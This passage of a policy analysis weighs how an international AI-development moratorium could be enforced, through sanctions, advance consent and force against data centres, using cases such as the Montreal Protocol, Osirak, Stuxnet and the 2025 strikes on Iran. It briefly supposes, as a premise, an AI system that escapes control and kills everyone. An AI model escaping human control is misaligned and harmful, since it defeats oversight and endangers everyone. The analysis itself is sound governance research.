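The Protocol also lets a state report its own failure. In 1995 Russia and four other former communist countries warned that they would miss the deadline for ending CFC use. The other parties helped Russia find money to close its CFC factories, but told it to stop exporting CFCs to most parties. Russia objected, accepted the help, and ended production in 2000, almost five years late.

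A larger breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. Nobody imposed sanctions. The violators were private companies, which the government had little to gain from protecting.

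An AI moratorium would share only some of the conditions that made this possible.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | AI moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies control supply | DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs | ASML makes all the most advanced chip-printing machines, and three firms make high-bandwidth memory |
| Parties can restrict trade in the product | Yes, for CFCs and the goods that contain them | Yes for chips, hardly at all for algorithms |
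| Users have a substitute | Companies soon developed other chemicals | People could keep existing models, which would not satisfy a leader who wants superintelligence |
| Gain from cheating | Cheaper refrigerators and foam | Perhaps a decisive military advantage |
| Time to correct a breach | Years | Perhaps months |

The largest difference between cutting CFCs and halting AI research is what a country gains by acting alone. In the late 1980s, American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth about 65 times the cost even if no other country cut them, mainly because fewer people would die of skin cancer. A government that stopped AI research alone might simply fall behind. Trade limits and aid could still bring most countries into a moratorium, because most have no realistic chance of building superintelligence and would want access to chips. These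 measures would do much less to restrain the United States or China.

### What the research says about punishment

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that punishment matters less than people assume. They think governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that most breaches come from unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled officials, or the time that big changes take. They therefore recommend that the other parties respond with questions, advice and aid. They support this with examples, mostly from arms control, environmental and financial agreements, but no statistical test. The argument fits Russia's CFC factories well and would also fit a small country that filed its chip register late, but it does not fit Syria's hidden weapons.

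In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that governments may comply so often because most treaties require little that they would not have done anyway. They call a treaty "deep" if it makes states behave very differently from how they would without it. States usually gain more by cheating on deep treaties, so those treaties need heavier penalties. Suppose the cost of cutting pollution rises with the square of the cut, so that a 10% cut costs a country 1 and a 30% cut costs it 9. Cheating on a treaty that requires the 30% cut saves nine times as much as cheating on one that requires the 10% cut, so the threatened penalty must be nine times as large.

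This argument also rests on a simple model and selected cases, but it seems right for a moratorium. A moratorium would be one of the deepest treaties ever written, because the leading companies would have to train any new model with a tiny fraction of the computation they use now.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, reviews 224 studies of treaties' effects and combines the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice under negotiators' control that seemed able to make other treaties more effective. This is weak support for Downs and his colleagues, because researchers cannot assign treaties to countries at random, and governments may accept strict enforcement mainly where they already plan to obey. An average across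 human rights, fishing and arms control is also a poor guide to any one treaty.

Nicholas Miller explained in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that counting only the cases where governments imposed sanctions understates their effect, because it leaves out governments that the threat deterred. Suppose 20 governments consider building a nuclear weapon and the threat of sanctions stops 16. The other four go ahead because they have little trade to lose, and imposing sanctions stops only one of them. Counting only those four gives a success rate of 25%, although the policy stopped 17 of the 20 governments.

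Miller tested this with data on nuclear programmes from 1950 to 2000. The United States passed laws in the late 1970s that made its threats credible. After that, countries that depended on it were less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme, but the sanctions it imposed did not stop programmes already under way. He also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up their attempts under American pressure. The evidence is limited mainly because few countries have ever tried to build the bomb. Countries that depend on the United States also tend to have its protection, so they have less need for nuclear weapons, although Miller treats the fear of losing that protection as part of the threat.

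Later studies mostly agree that obligations and threats can work before a violation starts. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made states less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the fact that states with little interest in them were more likely to join. In 2015, William Nordhaus simulated a "climate club" whose members charge a tariff on all imports from outsiders. Small tariffs brought most regions in when the required emissions cuts were modest, but ambitious cuts needed much larger tariffs. Bryan Early's book *Busted Sanctions* (2015) found that American sanctions failed far more often when other countries traded with the target or gave it aid, as China has done for Iran and North Korea.

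These findings suggest that sanctions could deter a country like Malaysia, which needs foreign chips and customers, from starting a forbidden AI project. They give much less reason to expect that sanctions would deter a superpower or stop a project that had already begun.

### A violator with a veto

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the best recent test of sanctions against a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Russia vetoed a Council resolution the next day. The United States, the European Union and others acted without the UN, and within four days of the invasion had moved to freeze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. Governments can act quickly if they have prepared the measures and agree on the culprit. But the sanctions had not ended the war by late 2026. The Russian economy shrank by only 1% or 2% in 2022, much less than the 8.5% the International Monetary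 Fund had forecast, partly because China and India bought more Russian oil.

An older dispute turned out better. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on nuclear weapons until the radar was gone, and in 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it and admitted the violation. This worked without the UN or economic sanctions because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the new treaty. The United States and China could each also withhold something the other wanted, though six years would be far too slow for AI.

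Other countries would find it much harder to punish the United States or China, because they depend on both. When China restricted exports of rare earth metals in April 2025, car factories in several countries ran short of magnets within weeks. The United States responded with limits on chip-design software, but lifted them in July as part of a deal to restore supplies. A government that wanted to punish the United States would risk losing Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and perhaps military protection. European governments faced a milder version of this problem in 2022, and kept buying Russian gas while they looked for other suppliers.

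Each government would also be tempted to leave sanctions to others. Suppose the Netherlands could raise the chance of stopping a forbidden American project by ten percentage points if it withheld ASML's machines and service engineers. Joining the sanctions would make sense if stopping the project was worth more to the Netherlands than ten times what it would lose. If Portugal could raise the chance by only 0.1 points, stopping the project would have to be worth more than 1,000 times Portugal's loss. The coalition would therefore depend on the few countries with significant leverage, which the violator would threaten first.

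China would be more likely than the United States to face joint punishment for breaking the treaty. If China broke it, the United States could ask Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany to cut off supplies, and they have already restricted some sales to China at American request. If the United States broke it, China would have to ask America's allies to punish the country that defends them, and few would probably agree. Chinese negotiators might therefore demand stronger guarantees, such as remote switches in American data centres, before giving up their own projects.

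### Too slow for a training run

Even a united coalition could not rely on sanctions to stop a training run that had already started. In the first section's example, the government that seized a data centre could finish a dangerous model in just under eight months. The Security Council took longer than that to sanction Iran after the 2006 referral. Snapback takes 30 days, which would be fast enough in theory.

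Stopping chip sales would barely slow the work, because the violator would already have its chips. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it had trained its largest model on 16,384 H100s, and that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run about 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had permanently destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 1.2% of them. At the same rate, a violator with no spare parts would lose between 5% and 6% of its chips in eight months. Financial sanctions would hurt the population more, but a leader who expected to win lasting supremacy within the year would probably wait them out.

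Sanctions are more likely to work against a secret project that has yet to build its data centre. Suppose construction takes 18 months and training takes eight. If other governments find the site halfway through construction, they have 17 months to act before training ends, and can still stop many of the chips from arriving. The treaty should therefore require penalties as soon as inspectors confirm an undeclared cluster, without waiting for evidence of training. Against a seized data centre, other states would need something that works in days, such as licences that expire, or would have to use the force that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows.

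Parties could also pay part of the penalty in advance by depositing money or gold with a neutral country. A party would automatically lose its deposit if the treaty agency found that it had committed a serious violation. This would remove the need to persuade anyone to act. However, the agency would have to be able to make the finding without the accused state's consent, and no realistic deposit would match the gain some leaders expect from superintelligence.

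### Testing the threat before relying on it

National laws would give the first evidence of whether other states would punish a violator. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American law required sanctions and gave the president almost no way to avoid them, and President Clinton imposed them at once. Congress exempted food exports two months later, after wheat farmers faced losing sales to Pakistan, and the government had lifted most of the other sanctions by the end of 2001. A party to an AI treaty that passed a similar law, with no exemption for its own exporters, would make a fairly credible threat. If every such law let the government waive the penalty in the national interest, a violator could expect friendly governments to do so.

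Researchers could also study the restored sanctions on Iran. Russia and China deny that these sanctions are in force, so comparing trade before and after their return in September 2025 would be unusually informative. If countries outside the Western alliance have cut their arms and technology sales to Iran, that would suggest automatic sanctions can work over the objections of two great powers. The war in Iran would complicate the comparison, since it may also have reduced trade.

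Governments could privately rehearse a harder case, in which the IAEA's equivalent for AI reports a secret American or Chinese project. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea could each write down what they would withhold and for how long. Officials could then estimate how much these combined measures would slow the project. If the four governments would offer only a statement of concern, it would be better to know that before relying on their help.

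Once a treaty was in force, the first small breach by the United States or China would be the most useful test of whether other states would act together. If the agency found that one of the two had moved 5,000 chips without giving notice, the other parties could withhold the next delivery of chips or machines until that country explained where the chips had gone. Governments unwilling to do this would be unlikely to risk their whole economies to respond to a major breach.

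## Could force be lawful, and would it stop a violation?

If sanctions would come too late to stop a training run, governments might turn to force. Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let them sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort, based on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Most governments and international lawyers would probably reject that argument if the project were still months from a dangerous result. Attacks on nuclear programmes have sometimes delayed them, but they have also ended inspections.

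### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which applies this rule to sabotage in the AI race, lists three exceptions: the target state consents, the Security Council authorises force, or a state defends itself against an actual or imminent attack. Article 51, on self-defence, is worded more narrowly and mentions only cases where "an armed attack occurs".

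A state may clearly use force against an attack that has begun, if its response is necessary and proportionate. Striking first, to forestall an attack that is about to begin, is more controversial. The usual test comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the need for such force had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

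Very few governments accept the use of force to prevent a more distant threat. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted self-defence against an imminent attack, but said that states must take more distant threats to the Security Council. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, opposes any loosening of Article 51. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice held that the article does not permit force to protect wider "perceived security interests". The main exceptions are Israel and the United States, which claimed a broader right in its 2002 security strategy.

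A forbidden training run doesn't fit well into any of these categories. Suppose satellites find a cluster six months from finishing such a run. Its owner has not attacked anyone and may not plan to. If the fear is that the system would escape control and kill everyone, including its makers, then the disaster would be an accident, whereas Article 51 is about attacks.

The drafters' best legal argument is that there might be no later chance to act. Britain rejects preventive force, but its government said in 2017 that whether an attack is imminent depends partly on how much damage it would do and whether there will be another opportunity to stop it. Both factors favour striking a project that could kill everyone immediately if it succeeded. But Britain also considers how probable the attack is, and nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take. The draft's presumption that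 unauthorised training is aimed at superintelligence may be useful between parties, but it is not evidence that a disaster is close.

A state can sometimes excuse an unlawful act by pleading necessity. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker, to burn its oil before more of it reached the coast, and no government protested. But the International Law Commission's articles do not let necessity excuse a breach of the most basic rules, including the ban on aggression. The plea might still cover quiet sabotage. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of the law on cyberattacks, calls Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, a use of force. Malware that ruined a training run without breaking any equipment might not count as force, though it would probably still violate the other state's sovereignty.

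### Could parties consent in advance?

Consent seems to offer a way to use force despite the Charter's limits, because a government may invite foreign forces onto its territory. The closest model is Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000. It gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the Assembly of heads of state decides to do so.

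The African Union has never used Article 4(h). In December 2015, as killings mounted in Burundi, the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 troops and threatened to invoke the article if the government refused to admit them. Burundi refused, saying it would treat the troops as invaders. The next month, the Union's heads of state decided not to send them.

Article 4(h) also restricts force much more than the AI draft does. It covers crimes that international law already defines, and African leaders must jointly authorise each intervention. Article XII of the AI draft would let a single party attack based on its own reading of the evidence.

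Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to the use of force against it. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule from which states cannot exempt themselves, and the ban on aggression is the standard example. Supporters of advance consent reply that force a state has agreed to isn't aggression. But a government whose data centre is about to be bombed will presumably object, and it is doubtful that its earlier consent would override that objection. The Institute of International Law, an association of leading scholars, resolved in 2011 that even military assistance promised by treaty requires a new request each time.

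Parties could make their consent a stronger legal basis for force by limiting it to specific measures. They might agree that, once the treaty agency had confirmed an undeclared cluster, other parties could switch off its chips remotely or seize them at a port. Disabling a chip through a mechanism that its owner knowingly accepted is much easier to defend than an airstrike.

Broad consent also makes abuse more likely. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee let Britain, Greece and Turkey take action to restore the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Athens, and Turkish troops are still there.

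A country that never joined the moratorium has not consented to any of its terms. The parties can promise each other not to retaliate for an attack on that country, but their promise would not make the attack lawful. For that, they would need authorisation from the Security Council or a genuine claim of self-defence.

Countries that leave the treaty could still face protective actions. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that resolution relied on the Council's own powers, which bind every UN member, and it did not authorise an attack.

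### "States will defend themselves anyway"

The drafters reply that governments protect themselves whatever a treaty says. This is hard to dispute as a prediction, because the United States and Israel have repeatedly used force against suspected weapons programmes without the UN Security Council's permission.

Legality still affects how difficult and risky an attack would be. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory, and the United States had to reroute a division by sea. A government that bombed a data centre would likewise need airspace, bases and intelligence from countries that might not want to share the blame. The promise not to retaliate would also be less reliable if other parties thought the attack illegal.

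The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, a critique of the American war on Iran that began in February 2026, argues that the United States has stopped even pretending to comply with the law. If so, the drafters are right that legal objections will not prevent attacks. But the limits they place on protective actions in Article XII are also legal rules, and a government that ignores the Charter could ignore them just as easily.

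### From Osirak to Stuxnet

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel claimed self-defence. Twelve days later the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no penalty on Israel.

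*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources to show that Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. The attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not previously existed, and which inspectors overlooked in the 1980s. Many people remember the strike as a success because Iraq never got a bomb, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build one, and only a war begun for other reasons stopped it. Saddam Hussein might have sought a bomb even without the attack, since he was already fighting Iran, but the strike clearly did not end the danger.

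Syria is better evidence that bombing can work. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a secret reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help, and Syria is not known to have tried again. It had one reactor, relied on a foreign supplier, and would have struggled to replace either.

*Attacking the Atom* (Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, 2011) compared attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War and found that force had delayed some programmes, though results varied widely. There are few cases, and several of the attacks were part of larger wars, so it is hard to separate the effect of the bombs from the effect of defeat.

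The bombing of Iraq in December 1998 shows what can happen when the attacker is wrong about the target. UN inspectors reported that Iraq was obstructing them and left the country, and the United States and Britain then bombed it for four days. They argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the Security Council's authorisation of force from the Gulf War, which Russia and China disputed. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq kept the inspectors out for almost four years after the bombing, so nobody could check the claims that led to the 2003 invasion during that time.

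Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, did less damage but cost less. In 2009 and 2010 it probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them within months, and its output of enriched uranium continued to rise. Estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost no time to two years. A similar attack on a training run could waste several weeks of work before anyone noticed, but the developer could then resume from an earlier saved copy.

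### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Both governments claimed self-defence. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that neither country's intelligence services had suggested a significant change in Iran's thinking about building a weapon, and that inspectors had regular access to Natanz and Fordow. Prime Minister Netanyahu said that Iran might be a year away from a bomb, or only months. On these facts, the strikes don't seem to meet the requirement that a threat leave "no moment for deliberation".

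Early estimates of the damage to Iran's nuclear program varied widely. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, unnamed officials told CNN that the centrifuges were largely intact, while the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years and Israel's atomic energy commission a delay of "many years". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought it "extremely unlikely" that centrifuges had survived at the three bombed sites, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

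The most useful public estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran come from American intelligence. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* reports that Iran could probably have built a bomb within three to six months before the strikes, and would have needed nine months to a year afterwards. The strikes therefore added about six months. Two more months of war in 2026 added nothing, partly because the United States mostly hit other targets.

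David Albright, a former inspector, is more positive. He told Iran International that the strikes had destroyed most of Iran's roughly 22,000 centrifuges, that it was no longer enriching uranium, and that it would need at least a year even to attempt a bomb. But the IAEA has not been able to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

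The bombing also left inspectors knowing less about Iran's nuclear program. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it on 13 June. The attack began that day, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces public threats of further American strikes, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. The Lebanese news site Lebanon24 reports that Iran's Assembly of Experts, the body that chooses the supreme leader, now considers it necessary to study leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

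Force also did not make Iran more willing to bargain. American analysts concluded in July that continued strikes were unlikely to soften its position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September they thought Iran was determined to continue the war and was considering a major escalation, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026).

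A moratorium could lose even more this way, because its inspectors would work permanently in declared data centres, and a government that had just been bombed would probably expel them from all its sites.

### Data centres as targets

A large data centre is much easier to hit than Fordow, which lies under about 80 metres of rock. Data centres usually stand above ground and stop working if they lose power or cooling. An attacker may not need a sophisticated air force. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

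The model's weights matter most, and they are much harder to destroy than the building that houses them. A trillion weights stored at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that regularly sends copies elsewhere could lose the building and continue from the latest copy.

The delay from a strike would then depend on what other chips the project could use. Suppose a government is training a model for eight months on 100,000 chips and has another 20,000 hidden. If a rival bombs the main site after six months, the remaining two months of work would take ten months on the hidden chips, a delay of eight months. If the rival attacks after one month, the remaining seven months of work would take 35 months, a delay of 28. Early strikes are therefore much more useful, but the evidence of a violation is also weakest early on.

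Bombing would therefore work best against a country that could not replace its chips. 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price implied by the draft's figures, which a rich state could afford if it could find a seller. A strike on a non-party already cut off from chip supplies might stop its project for years, as the bombing of Syria's reactor did to its nuclear program. The United States designs most AI chips and China makes some of its own, so either could recover sooner.

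Attackers could also target expertise. An Israeli diplomatic source quoted in Arab News' *Iran nuclear program ‘set back’ but not wiped out* claimed that Israel had seriously undermined Iran's know-how by killing scientists and officials and attacking universities whose data centres held their work. Outsiders cannot check this claim. Such attacks would work even less well against AI research, because researchers publish much of what they know and many thousands of people could take over the work. Article XII mentions only attacks on hardware and facilities, but its list is not exhaustive, so it should explicitly forbid killing researchers.

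Even in a lawful war, an attacker may target only military objectives. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that commercial data centres may qualify in some circumstances if they support military uses of AI. A company's training cluster that did no military work would not qualify, however dangerous its model might become. Sites with both military and civilian uses are harder to judge. The Intercept (2026) points out that Microsoft reserves some of its data centres for the Pentagon, but the separation is not always clear, and a strike could shut down hospitals or banks. Under the draft, attackers should limit civilian harm where practical, "subject to mission requirements". This is weaker than the law of war, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

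### Attacking a nuclear power

None of the countries in these cases had nuclear weapons. When the United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, it approached the Soviet Union about helping. President Johnson decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb a few weeks later.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to expect similar restraint over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and it is hard to imagine starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the paper suggests a government might take that risk again to deny a rival a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

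The other side might misread an attack. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Nevada would probably require a long-range missile, and American officers might not be able to tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead. A cyberattack is less likely to be mistaken for a nuclear attack, but malware in a power grid could look like preparation for a larger war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists related research questions, including how a state could show that it would strike only data centres and which emergency channels might stop a conflict from growing.

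Whether the risk is worth taking depends heavily on what one believes about superintelligence. Let *r* be the chance that the project causes a catastrophe if nobody attacks it, *k* the share of that risk an attack would remove, and *w* the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war. If the two disasters were equally bad, attacking would reduce the total risk only if

*r* × *k* > *w*.

With *r* at 10% and *k* at 30%, the chance of nuclear war would have to be below 3%. Someone who is almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone could accept a chance of nearly 30%, or more, since people would probably survive a nuclear war. That person should still want to know why *k* is so low, because if the project would resume a few months later, the attacker would soon face the same choice again.

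### Force as a pretext

A government might also attack to win the race. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) urged American officials to rehearse situations in which they might act to keep China from building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The think tank also advised preparing to copy or steal the technology if China got it first. Contingency planning is normal, but Chinese officials who read both recommendations would have reason to doubt that an American strike was meant to protect humanity.

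The war with Iran shows why the draft's rules against regime change and wider military aims are needed. Preventing Iran from getting a nuclear weapon was one of the war's stated aims, but The Straits Times reports that American attacks concentrated on Iran's conventional forces, leadership and arms industry.

The rules would be hard to enforce, because the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The earlier version, Article XII from *If Anyone Builds It*, would have required the council to report on each attack to a conference of all the parties. The November draft dropped this requirement, although a public report would give smaller countries one of the few ways they have to object.

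Two further conditions would help. A party should not be allowed to attack a site while the host government is letting inspectors in. That rule would have allowed the inspectors' visit to Isfahan in June 2025 to go ahead. The attacker should also have to open its own data centres to the other parties within a day of striking. A government that feared superintelligence would lose little by agreeing, while one that wanted to build it first would probably refuse.

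### What would change this assessment

The law could shift if many governments said publicly that an uncontrolled AI project could count as an imminent threat. The UN General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons came about a year and a half after the Assembly requested it, and the Court could not decide whether using them would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. Governments should therefore seek an opinion well before they need it. A Security Council resolution authorising force against states outside the treaty in defined circumstances would settle more of the legal question, if the permanent members could agree on one.

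An AI company could test how long a strike would delay training by switching off one of its data centres without warning during a large training run and measuring how long its engineers took to resume elsewhere. If they needed a week, bombing would achieve little unless the attacker could find nearly all of the company's chips. If they needed a year, a single strike might leave enough time for diplomacy.

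Iran may eventually provide the best evidence on whether force would stop a violation. If inspectors return and find the missing uranium buried at the bombed sites, the 2025 strikes will look more effective than they do now. But if Iran moved it to an undisclosed site, governments should expect an AI developer to hide its files too, which would be easier because they fit on a pocket-sized drive.
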